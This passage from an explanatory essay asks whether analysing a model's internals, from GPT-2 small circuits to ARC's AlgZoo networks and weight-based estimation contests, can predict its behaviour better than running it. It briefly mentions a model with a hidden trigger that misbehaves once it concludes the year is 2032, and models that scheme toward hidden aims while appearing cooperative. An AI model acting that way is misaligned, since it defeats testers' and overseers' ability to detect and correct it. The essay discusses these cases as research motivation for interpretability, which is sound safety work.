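The researchers fitted the first two simplifications to 1,000 training strings. These simplifications went wrong because they kept only what varied most in those strings, including coarse properties such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. If a string has only one open bracket at an odd depth, the head can find it from this property alone. With open brackets at depths 3 and 5, the head needs a finer distinction. If that distinction accounts for little of the variation in the training strings, the simplification discards it, even though the model needs it to generalise.

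Fitting the simplification to more varied text might help, as Friedman and colleagues suggest. But a feature that varies little can still be very important, and researchers rarely know in advance what unfamiliar text a model will be given.

The same gap appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. When the researchers simplified one head at a time, the model's predictions matched the original's less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although more deeply nested Java made no clear difference. The gap was largest where the model had to close a bracket or repeat a name from earlier in the code. One head seemed to be an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. When the researchers simplified it, 75% of the model's repeated-word predictions stayed the same on Java, but as few as 61% did on an unfamiliar language.

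*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found a similar problem in GPT-2 small when it tested the Mary-and-John circuit on sentences that also repeat the other name. The published circuit did better than the whole model, so a forecast based on it would have predicted too few mistakes. The circuit includes the signal that "John" is a repeat but omits the matching signal for "Mary", which contributes to the full model's mistakes. The circuit matched the model much better when the researchers restored the missing connections, 10 for a name that occurs twice and 20 for one that occurs three times. All the original parts were still in use, so the published account had identified the right heads but too few of their inputs.

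### Predicting whether an answer will be right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for one or two internal variables that a model uses to solve a task, and used them to predict whether its answer would be correct. This requires less than building a simplified model, which has to reproduce everything that matters to the output. Most of their experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with about 65 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small.

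| Task | Internal variable |
|---|---|
| Name the person who occurs only once in a Mary-and-John sentence | Whether that name comes first or second |
| Say whether a price lies between two limits | Two variables, one for each limit |
| Name the country a city is in | The country |
| Answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | The position of the chosen answer |
| Follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books | Whether to refuse |

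To locate a variable, the researchers used interchange interventions on examples the model had answered correctly. They copied the values along a small set of directions in the residual stream from one run to another, and searched for a set where this changed the answer in the way the variable's supposed role implied.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the variable still works on a new input. For example, in "Then, Ann and Tom were working at the office. Tom decided to give a book to", the name that occurs once, Ann, comes first.

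1. Run the model on this sentence and save the values of the position variable.
2. Insert them into a run on a sentence that the model is known to get right, such as one about Mary and John.
3. Check whether the answer is now the first name in that sentence, "Mary".
4. Repeat with many other sentences.

The score is the share of successful swaps:

score = (1/k) × (number of the k swaps that give the expected answer)

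A high score means the variable has a clear value that works in many contexts, so the method predicts a correct answer. A low score suggests the model has not carried out its usual procedure.

The main alternative predictor was the model's confidence, meaning the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer. Huang and colleagues also trained ordinary probes to predict correctness from activations, without checking whether the model used what the probes detected. They then changed the inputs in ten ways that left the task the same. These changes lowered the model's accuracy by 1 to 27 percentage points.

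The table covers seven of the ten changes. Each number is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For confidence, the table shows the best of four versions.

| Task | Change to the input | Confidence, familiar | Simulation, familiar | Confidence, changed | Simulation, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
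| Names | Chinese names | 0.935 | 0.999 | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Prices | Different currency symbol | 0.804 | 0.907 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Cities | Japanese labels | 0.836 | 0.908 | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Cities | Examples only from Suriname | 0.836 | 0.908 | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions | Misleading extra option | 0.810 | 0.785 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Longer passage | 0.682 | 0.919 | 0.931 | 0.860 |
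| Harry Potter | Reworded question | 0.682 | 0.919 | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes, and its average score was about 14% higher than that of the earlier methods. Its advantage was greatest when the model did poorly. In the city task, each prompt began with two solved examples from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and simulation both scored about 0.93. With examples from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the score for confidence fell to 0.74, while the score for simulation stayed at 0.93.

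Access to activations did not guarantee accurate predictions on changed inputs. A probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.955 on familiar price questions but only 0.627 when the currency changed. A similar probe scored 0.444 on reworded name questions, which is worse than guessing. Many internal features predicted whether the model would answer familiar inputs correctly. Few still did so on changed inputs, and most of those affected the model's answer.

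The exam questions were the hardest case for the method. Huang and colleagues knew how the model picks an option, but not how it works out the answers to questions on international law or abstract algebra. On familiar questions, the model's confidence predicted correctness slightly better than the method did.

As a fair test, the study does well on changed inputs but not on fixing predictions in advance. Counterfactual simulation needs the model's activations on the input in question, plus *k* more runs for the swaps. It can detect a wrong answer when nobody knows the right one, but it takes more computation than running the model. Value probing, which measures how clearly the variable takes one of its usual values, needs less computation. It can be applied to the prompt alone, giving a prediction before the model answers, but it was less accurate, scoring 0.611 on Chinese names.

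Both methods also predict only whether an answer is right. If it is wrong, they don't say what the model will write instead.

### Predicting which rule a model has learned

It is possible to make a prediction without any activations from the new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. They chose the training strings so that two different rules would give the right answer:

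- **Equal count:** the string has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- **Nested:** the counts are equal, and at no point have more parentheses closed than opened.

The training data contained only strings that satisfy both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule, such as "(())", or neither, such as "(()". The test strings were like "())(", which has equal counts but is not properly nested, so a model's answers to them show which rule it follows.

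The models had one to three layers and 53,000 to 153,000 parameters. They also differed in number of heads, random starting weights, order of training data and strength of weight decay, a training method that pushes weights towards zero. All of them were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so a forecaster who saw only a model's past answers could not tell which rule it had learned.

On the test strings, 66 of the models followed the equal-count rule perfectly, and 28 gave the nested rule's answer at least 90% of the time. Another 18 judged a string mainly by its first symbol. They could not have been doing this on familiar strings, because it would have caused many mistakes. Li and colleagues suspect that this behaviour was left over from early training and that other parts of the model had learned to suppress it, but only on familiar data.

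The researchers looked at attention from the end of the string while the models processed familiar strings. In some heads, this attention separated positions where too many parentheses had closed from other positions. The researchers counted a head as hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant strings, and predicted that a model with such a head would follow the nested rule.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave the nested rule's answer on more than half of the test strings. But the method found only 68% of the models that behaved this way, because the rest had no recognisable head. This was to be expected, because *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) had proved that a transformer can solve bracket tasks with attention patterns that look nothing like the obvious algorithm.

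Li and colleagues then compared predictions from the attention patterns with predictions based only on the training settings, such as depth and weight decay, and on how other models had behaved. Scores are on the same scale as before, and all the predictions are for models the researchers had set aside.

| Basis for the prediction | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
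| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The internals helped only when the forecaster had not seen other models with the same settings. Even then, general statistics, such as how much attention goes to the end of the string, predicted behaviour slightly better than the attention heads that researchers had chosen for their meaning.

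The study also included 79 language models of about 19 million parameters each, which turned statements into questions. From "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model could form "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" or wrongly move the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Of the models with a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary on familiar sentences, 76% followed the correct rule, and they made up 85% of all the models that did. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the correct rule. Predicting it for every model would therefore have been right 67% of the time, and checking for the head was only slightly more accurate.

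### Does the variable have to cause the behaviour?

Huang and colleagues concluded that only features the model uses can reliably predict its behaviour. Li and colleagues found an exception in the question task, where ablating the predictive heads changed the models' use of the correct rule by less than one percentage point on average.

In the parentheses task, the researchers ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. As expected, models whose heads consistently attended to the errors in a string became less likely to follow the nested rule. Models with heads whose preference depended on how the string ended became more likely to follow it, so these heads had been making the nested rule less likely even though their presence predicted it.

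That surprising result depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on the test strings. When the researchers instead sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the prediction, ablating the heads usually made models with either type less likely to follow the nested rule. The heads used for the prediction may therefore have been more involved in the behaviour than the surprising result suggests.

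The two studies also involve different kinds of prediction. Li and colleagues compared many models, so a head can help predict which rule a model follows if training tends to produce the two together, even if the rule doesn't depend on the head. They liken this to genetic studies that link red hair to a person's response to painkillers. Huang and colleagues studied one model on familiar inputs and then on changed ones, where a feature the model doesn't use can easily stop tracking the answer. Their situation is more relevant to GPT-2 small, because nobody has hundreds of similarly trained GPT-2s to compare to learn what a particular head indicates.

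Ablation's effects on familiar inputs may be a poor guide to its effects on new ones. In the parentheses models, ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings, and the two effects were weakly correlated (0.24).

### Internal and behavioural forecasts in 2026

An official NeurIPS competition on this question ran in the second half of 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which is built on the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), where AI systems solve difficult mathematical problems.

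Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still solve most of the changed versions. The changes include new names, a different setting, irrelevant information, typing errors and rewording. Such changes can affect even strong models. For example, rewording one problem reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 100% to 60%.

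The organisers planned a public set of 150 problems and a hidden test set of 30. With at least eight models, the hidden set gives about 240 cases. The ranking depends on the share of these an entry classifies correctly. An entry with a true accuracy of 60% could score 6 points higher or lower by chance, so small differences between the top entries would mean little. The contest has one track for models of any size and another for models below 10 billion parameters.

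In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence as it reasoned was right 69% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. The results varied by 7 to 10 points between subsets of the data, so the classifier was probably more accurate than the probe.

The design meets two of the three conditions well, since the changed problems are new and entrants commit to an answer before seeing the results. But the rules allow entrants to use token probabilities and other behavioural statistics as well as weights and activations, so a winning entry would show that interpretability works only if it depended on the internals. The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website gave 25 October as the deadline for entries and 11 December as the date of the workshop. No results appear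 to have been public by early December.

Three other comparisons from late 2026 favour internal signals in some settings but not all. They concern the detection of failures during or after a run:

- *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tried to detect when AI agents had failed at a task. On the scale where 0.5 is guessing, internal activations scored 0.78 and a summary of the transcript's text 0.81. When the researchers replaced the simulator that the agent dealt with, the text method fell to 0.55, while the internal one rose to 0.81.
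- *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compared alarms that watch a model as it writes. In one model, a probe gave an early alarm for 75% of failures, compared with at most 41% for rules based on repeated text or low confidence. On a narrower measure of timely warning, only an adapted version of the probe stayed ahead.
- *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied false statements about images. Internal methods were clearly better at detecting errors that came from the model's expectations about language, but had no consistent advantage on errors that depended on the image.

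The agent result resembles that of Huang and colleagues, because in both cases the internal signal remained useful after a change that made an external one much less useful. But such an alarm can be used without understanding how the model works. It also requires data from the run itself, so it can't be used to predict which inputs will cause problems before the model runs on them.

### Which grades of prediction have researchers reached?

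Knowledge of the internals clearly predicts behaviour at Grade 1, more examples of a known task. The evidence for Grade 2, the same task on changed inputs, is good but qualified. Huang and colleagues predicted whether a model would succeed on changed inputs, though their best method had to run the model on each one. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a model would apply to new strings before it had seen any of them, but they had to learn from many similar models.

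The evidence for grade 3, predicting a failure that nobody has yet seen, consists of a few individual cases. Gao and colleagues derived two bracket-counting failures from a sparse model's circuit. Li and colleagues cite another case, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used attention patterns from a counting task to construct a kind of visual illusion that misled the model. In both cases, the researchers needed to know how the model computed something, not only where it stored the result. A variable that only tracks success can be used to flag answers that are likely to be wrong, but not to work out which new input to try.

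No study has reached Grade 4, which requires predicting the output on any ordinary text. The simplified models of Friedman and colleagues came closest in form because they produced a full set of predictions, but those predictions became unreliable when the inputs changed.

None of the successful predictions used a complete account of a model. In the name task, one variable with two possible values separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. This worked because the answer depends on a single step, which researchers had already identified. They also needed a set of solved examples to find where a new model stores the variable. On exam questions, where they knew only how the model selects an option, the same approach predicted correctness little better than the model's own confidence did.

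Researchers can use a single variable inside the model to answer a narrow question about a task they already understand, but the model's prediction of the next word in ordinary text may depend on many variables that nobody has identified.

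## Can analysis of the weights replace running the model on samples?

Every prediction described so far needed a run of the model, if only to check it. A Grade 5 result, which is a bound or a mechanistic estimate derived from the weights, would not need one. A bound is proven, while a mechanistic estimate relies on assumptions that may fail. Researchers have produced both, but only for networks much smaller or simpler than GPT-2 small.

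### Proving how accurate a small transformer is

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to pick the largest of several numbers and wrote several proofs, each giving a lower bound on its accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which supported the work, looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* compares the proofs by length and by how close each bound comes to the true accuracy.

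The longest proof consists of running the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy. The shortest shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any model. The proofs in between use structure the researchers found in the network. With a better understanding of the network, they could prove the same bound in fewer steps, or a tighter bound in the same number.

Suppose the model picks the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. If the network's structure made it possible to consider only three of the numbers at a time, a proof would have to check only about 262,000 cases. But it would then have to allow for the worst effect the fourth number could have, so the bound would be looser.

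These allowances add up. A network might have 100 small side effects, each of which can shift a score by 0.01 in either direction. If they are unrelated, they will mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.1 in total. Unless we can rule out that they all push the same way, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 1. The shorter proofs by Gross and colleagues gave looser bounds.

ARC considers proofs about large networks unworkable because it is often very hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although it would be surprising if they weren't. ARC therefore prefers to assume there is no pattern until somebody points one out, and then revise the estimate. Gabriel Wu, then a visiting researcher at ARC, used this approach on the same transformer. Wu's estimates were much closer to its true accuracy than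 the proven bounds, but they came without a guarantee.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC wants its estimates to be mechanistic, which roughly means that they don't rely on untested inputs behaving like tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network that a simple analysis predicts will output 0 on average, but that outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic method would keep the predicted average of 0 for the untested inputs, so if there are about a million possible inputs, it would put the overall average at about 0.0001.

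That answer would be badly wrong if the network always output 1. ARC holds that such a striking regularity must have a reason in the network's structure, and that the method should get the right answer when given an explanation of that structure.

In another of ARC's examples, a circuit takes 100 bits as input and its average output is 0.49. Sampling would need about 10,000 runs to distinguish this from 0.5. But if an explanation shows that only the first ten bits affect the output, checking all 1,024 combinations of those bits gives the exact average.

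The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that something like this is always possible. With *N* random runs, the average squared error of a sampling estimate is the variance of the output divided by *N*. According to the principle, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator G that does at least as well for about the same amount of computation:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ (1/N) × E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

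M is the network, θ is its weights, and π is the explanation, whose size is at most a fixed multiple of the network's. The input has two parts, the context *c* and *x*. The estimator is given *c* and has to estimate the average output over all values of *x*. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the error of sampling.

The random context prevents a trivial solution. If there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could include its value, but there are too many possible contexts to list an answer for each.

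A good explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so ARC has a version of the conjecture in which a second procedure runs alongside the network's training and builds the explanation as training proceeds, using an amount of compute comparable to that of the training.

ARC expects the explanation to be written in a formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would read it and calculate the estimate. The circuits that researchers have described in GPT-2 small, by contrast, are meant for people to understand.

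### Measuring understanding in bits

An estimate can be accurate by luck, so ARC also wants a way to tell when an explanation is complete. It calls its method surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the checks that the explanation required and that could have turned out otherwise. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems given the explanation.

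ARC works through a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each true or false. The circuit outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. If each output were a coin toss, this would amount to 256 bits of surprise. Noticing patterns in the gates reduces the total:

| What the explanation points out | Explanation | Remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which is true three times out of four | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
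| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last pattern solves the puzzle. It means one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other, so the circuit computes "A or not A", which is always true.

ARC considers a trained network fully understood when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it. At that point, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. A lookup table may be good enough for a model that has simply memorised a list of facts, because there may be no explanation with a lower total surprise. If the model uses a general rule, an explanation based on that rule will probably do better.

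### AlgZoo: from 10 parameters to 432

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as test cases for these ideas. It focuses on the networks ARC had studied longest, which take a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

These are recurrent networks. They read one number at a time and keep a running state *h*, a list of *d* values that starts at zero:

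h ← ReLU(A·h + B·x)

Here *x* is the next number in the sequence, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last of *n* numbers, the network multiplies the state by a third matrix, C, to get a score for each position. Its answer is the position with the highest score.

The parameters are easy to count. B has one weight for each value in the state, A connects every value to every other and to itself, and C has a row of *d* weights for each of the *n* positions. The total is

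d + d² + nd

With d = 16 and n = 10, this is 16 + 256 + 160 = 432. ARC's researchers studied three sizes in detail, using random inputs from a normal distribution:

| State size *d* | Sequence length *n* | Parameters | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Fully |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partly |

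The smallest network only has to identify which of two numbers is smaller. The possible pairs of inputs form a plane, which ReLU divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the network's two scores is a weighted sum of the inputs. In four of the wedges, the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, the two weights in the sum differ by about 1 part in 2,048, and the network is right except in a thin sliver. The size of the sliver gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close. The explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits, which plausibly matches the optimisation needed to make those weights so nearly equal.

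The 32-parameter network takes three numbers as input, so it has more regions to check. Checking them one at a time would give an explanation with too much surprise to count as understanding. The researchers found approximate symmetries in the weights, which reduced both the number of calculations and the total surprise. They made two estimates of the accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They also used what they had learned to write by hand a network of this type that is 99.99% accurate. ARC is less certain that this counts as full understanding than it is for the smallest network.

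The 432-parameter model has too many regions to check, because their number grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. The researchers instead looked for features, as they would in a larger model. One neuron approximately stores the largest number so far, leaving out the most recent one. Another stores how much the most recent number raised that maximum. Three more store the gap between a maximum and the most recent number. One of these uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, and the other two each leave out one particular recent number. Leaving a number out is useful because, when that number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

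The researchers used the idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But they could explain only five of the 16 neurons in the trained network. Most of the other 11 have many more connections, and the researchers could not match most of the trained neurons to those in the handmade network. Their descriptions were approximate, and the errors grew as they moved to more complex neurons.

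They therefore could not calculate from the weights why the accuracy is 95.3%. Sampling can easily estimate the accuracy itself. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, and 10,000 runs would give the accuracy to within roughly 0.2 percentage points, using fewer multiplications in total than GPT-2 small needs to process one token. ARC says that matching this efficiency with a mechanistic estimate would be a major breakthrough, and has set it as an open challenge. Since one estimate could be right by chance, a method has to do well on average over many altered versions of the network.

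### Beating sampling on random networks

Mechanistic estimates have beaten sampling on networks with far more weights, but only on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied plain networks made of layers of neurons, with random weights and random inputs from a normal distribution. The method estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any input.

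The first layer shows why this is possible. Each neuron adds up its inputs, multiplied by its weights. The sum follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and its variance *s*² is the sum of the squared weights. After ReLU, the neuron's average activation is exactly

s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4s

Later layers are harder because their inputs are correlated and no longer follow a normal distribution. Wu and colleagues handle this with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order cumulants describe how much the activations vary and how they vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. The method works as follows:

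1. Start with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly.
2. At each weight matrix, combine the cumulants according to the weights.
3. At each ReLU, approximate the function with polynomials and calculate the new cumulants, ignoring nearly all of those above a chosen order *K*.
4. At the output, read off the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so the higher cumulants tend to be small. The average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ, where *n* is the number of neurons in each layer. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method needs a factor of *n* less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, if the depth is fixed and the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU.

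With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions did about 1,000 times better than sampling on networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times better on networks with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling when *K* reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The method often takes longer to run than sampling because the researchers did not optimise their code for the hardware.

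The method beats sampling on a network of this kind with four hidden layers and about 328,000 weights. It still can't handle the 432-parameter network, because that network is trained. Training can make a few higher-order cumulants important, and a method that drops the high orders will miss them. Wu and colleagues have guarantees only for untrained networks.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the remaining task is to update the explanation after each step of training. ARC expects this to be much harder. For one intermediate case, a very wide two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained, it has reported substantial progress but not a full solution.

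### A contest on deeper networks

In May 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited others to improve on these methods. ARC acknowledged in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would not use sampling.

The task was to estimate the average activation of every neuron in the last layer of a random ReLU network. AIcrowd scored each entry by

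score = squared error × max(*m*, computation used / computation allowed)

so a lower score is better. Saving computation helps until the share used falls to a set minimum, *m*, which keeps very cheap but inaccurate entries from winning. The contest's first main phase used networks with 256 neurons per layer and 32 layers, much deeper than those on which Wu and colleagues had done well.

*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), written by an entrant with help from a language model, summarised the published methods when that phase closed in August. Pure cumulant methods lost to methods that ran the network. One successful approach replaced random inputs with 66,048 directions spread as evenly as possible. This made the expected error about a third lower than with the same number of random directions taken in opposite pairs. The best new cumulant method had 77% less error than ARC's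 third-order version, but still about eight times as much as the evenly spread inputs.

The first version of the survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, explains that depth causes the trouble because small errors in the estimated averages pass from layer to layer without fading, so they build up. The gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold with four layers to 1.3-fold with 32. The fourth-order calculation ran out of memory.

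Width has the opposite effect. jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic method with sampling on networks of different shapes, giving both the same amount of computation. The depth at which they were equally accurate rose from less than 24 layers for networks with 64 neurons per layer to at least 48 for networks with 1,024. They were about equally accurate at the size used in the contest. However, the comparison allowed only 512 sampling runs, and contest entrants had enough computation for tens of thousands. More runs make sampling more accurate, but more computation doesn't improve the simple analytic method.

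The public results don't settle which approach is best. The organisers removed two entries at the top of the leaderboard, as no published technique could explain their accuracy. The entry that then took first place was several times more accurate than the method using evenly spread inputs, but how it worked was unpublished. Prizes also depend on a later test with new networks.

For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 1,024 neurons and 16 layers, which should suit analytic methods better. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that weights an analytic estimate at 75% and sampling at 25%, and reports a 25% improvement over its baseline. Mixtures like this are useful, but they still rely on sampling, so they don't show that analysis can replace running the model.

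### Estimating very rare outputs

Sampling is weakest when an event is too rare to appear in the sample. Rare failures can still matter, because they may become much more common when the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers might never write an input convincing enough to trigger the change, but the model would still contain the step that checks the year.

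*Competing with sampling* describes how structure could help estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the failure is then 10⁻¹⁸. Observing it once by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while about 3 million runs would be enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately. The calculation depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability of the failure would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

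Hilton and Gabriel Wu tested several methods of estimating the probability of a rare event on language models with one to four layers, the largest with around a million parameters. The inputs were random strings of independently chosen tokens. The event was that a particular token, such as "tree", became the model's most likely next token. This event had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Hilton and Wu established the true probabilities with many more runs.

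Their best method based on the internals ran the model on many inputs and split each final activation vector into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, so 100,000 inputs gave 10 billion artificial combinations, which a sorting trick can process quickly. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, and it uses only the last layer.

The main alternative was importance sampling, which deliberately chooses inputs that make the rare event more likely and then corrects for the choice:

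estimated probability = average of [1 if the event occurs, otherwise 0] × p(x)/q(x)

Here p(x) is the input's normal probability and q(x) is its probability under the new distribution. If the new distribution makes an input 1,000 times more likely, that input counts a thousandth as much.

On actual language models, Hilton found that importance sampling, a cleverer way of choosing test inputs, did best. The available method based on the internals came second, and plain sampling was among the worst. The distinction between sampling and analysing the internals isn't sharp, since importance sampling chose its inputs using gradients calculated through the model's weights.

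On untrained networks, the order was reversed. Wu and colleagues used the cumulant method to estimate the probability that an output would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 runs. The typical error was less than 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, which are a hundred times too small for that many runs to detect reliably. The method remained more accurate than all the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 100 times smaller still.

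### Objections and ARC's replies

ARC's own researchers have published some of the most serious doubts about the programme. *Alignment Research Center's A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) acknowledges that nobody at ARC has a clear definition of "mechanistic". Without that word, the matching sampling principle would be trivial, because sampling matches itself. ARC replies that its researchers agree on particular cases well enough to guide their work, and that they can test without a definition whether an algorithm is competitive with sampling.

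A deeper problem is how to describe the structure that training creates. The same post says that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC's researchers currently favour explanations that work like data compression, describing a process that would typically produce weights like the network's.

Another objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them would reveal nothing that running the network would not. ARC replies that an observer could record the structure as it forms during training. But OpenAI published GPT-2 small's finished weights without a record of its training, so researchers who needed one would probably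 have to train a similar model from scratch.

The methods for random networks also have trouble with ordinary text, because they rely on inputs that follow a simple formula and web pages do not. ARC would accept learning about the text from samples, since nothing has optimised the text to make a model look safe. It would insist on deduction only for what the model does with the text, because training has optimised the model to look good. ARC has barely begun to work on this part.

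Even if good explanations exist, they may be too hard to find. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by ARC's new executive director, says it is very likely that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, but more likely than not that finding the explanation is much harder than training the network. It puts the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and adds that if the programme fails, this may well become clear within 6 to 12 months.

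### Comparing 432 parameters with 124 million

GPT-2 small has about 288,000 times as many parameters as the AlgZoo network that ARC could not fully explain. ARC doesn't require that a person be able to read and remember the whole explanation, which would be impossible for a network of GPT-2 small's size. An algorithm that worked on small trained networks might therefore also work on large ones, without anyone following its steps.

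Network size is also a poor measure of difficulty. Wu and colleagues beat sampling on random networks with hundreds of thousands of weights, and their method improves as the layers get wider. The 432-parameter network is hard because training has given it structure that no current method fully captures. GPT-2 small was also trained, on a far more varied task, and it has attention heads, which the methods for random networks don't cover.

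The failure on AlgZoo is also compatible with the partial successes in GPT-2 small, because AlgZoo was judged by a stricter standard. Finding the attention heads that make GPT-2 small predict "Mary" rather than "John" does not require calculating how often the model will be right. By that weaker standard, explaining five neurons in the 432-parameter network would also count as a success.

The comparison does show that Grade 5 is a long way off for GPT-2 small as a whole. Sampling can measure the accuracy of a network with a few hundred trained weights in a fraction of a second, and researchers can't yet match that by analysing the weights. If they could do so for GPT-2 small, they would be able to estimate averages and the probabilities of rare failures from its weights. Running the model once would still be the obvious way to learn which word it predicts after a particular sentence.

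## If small models could be read, would behavioural tests become unnecessary?

Researchers with a complete account of GPT-2 small would probably still run behavioural tests, though for different reasons than now. Programmers can read every line of the software they write, but they still test it because they misread code and can't foresee everything users will type. Researchers would face the same problems with a model they could read. Researchers today disagree about whether anyone could produce such an account and whether trying is a good use of their time.

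### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao defends the attempt to understand a model from its internals in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 essay that gives a personal view, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. Gao compares studying a model from the outside to debugging with print statements, where a programmer displays a value or two, reruns the program and guesses what went wrong. Each run gives only a little information, which can be misleading. Studying the internals is more like using a debugger, which lets the programmer pause the program and inspect its variables, often exposing several wrong assumptions at once.

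The arithmetic partly supports this. A pass-or-fail test gives at most one bit, so a tester with 1,000 possible explanations for a behaviour needs at least ten tests to be sure of identifying the right one. If two explanations predict the same output on every input the tester can think of, the tester can't distinguish them by testing. Gao is thinking of cases such as scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

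The variables in a debugger have names that a programmer chose, but a model's neurons don't. Anyone can record every activation in GPT-2 small, yet researchers still can't predict its output from a description of its internals. The debugger analogy is a better fit for what interpretability would offer if it succeeded than for what access to the weights offers now.

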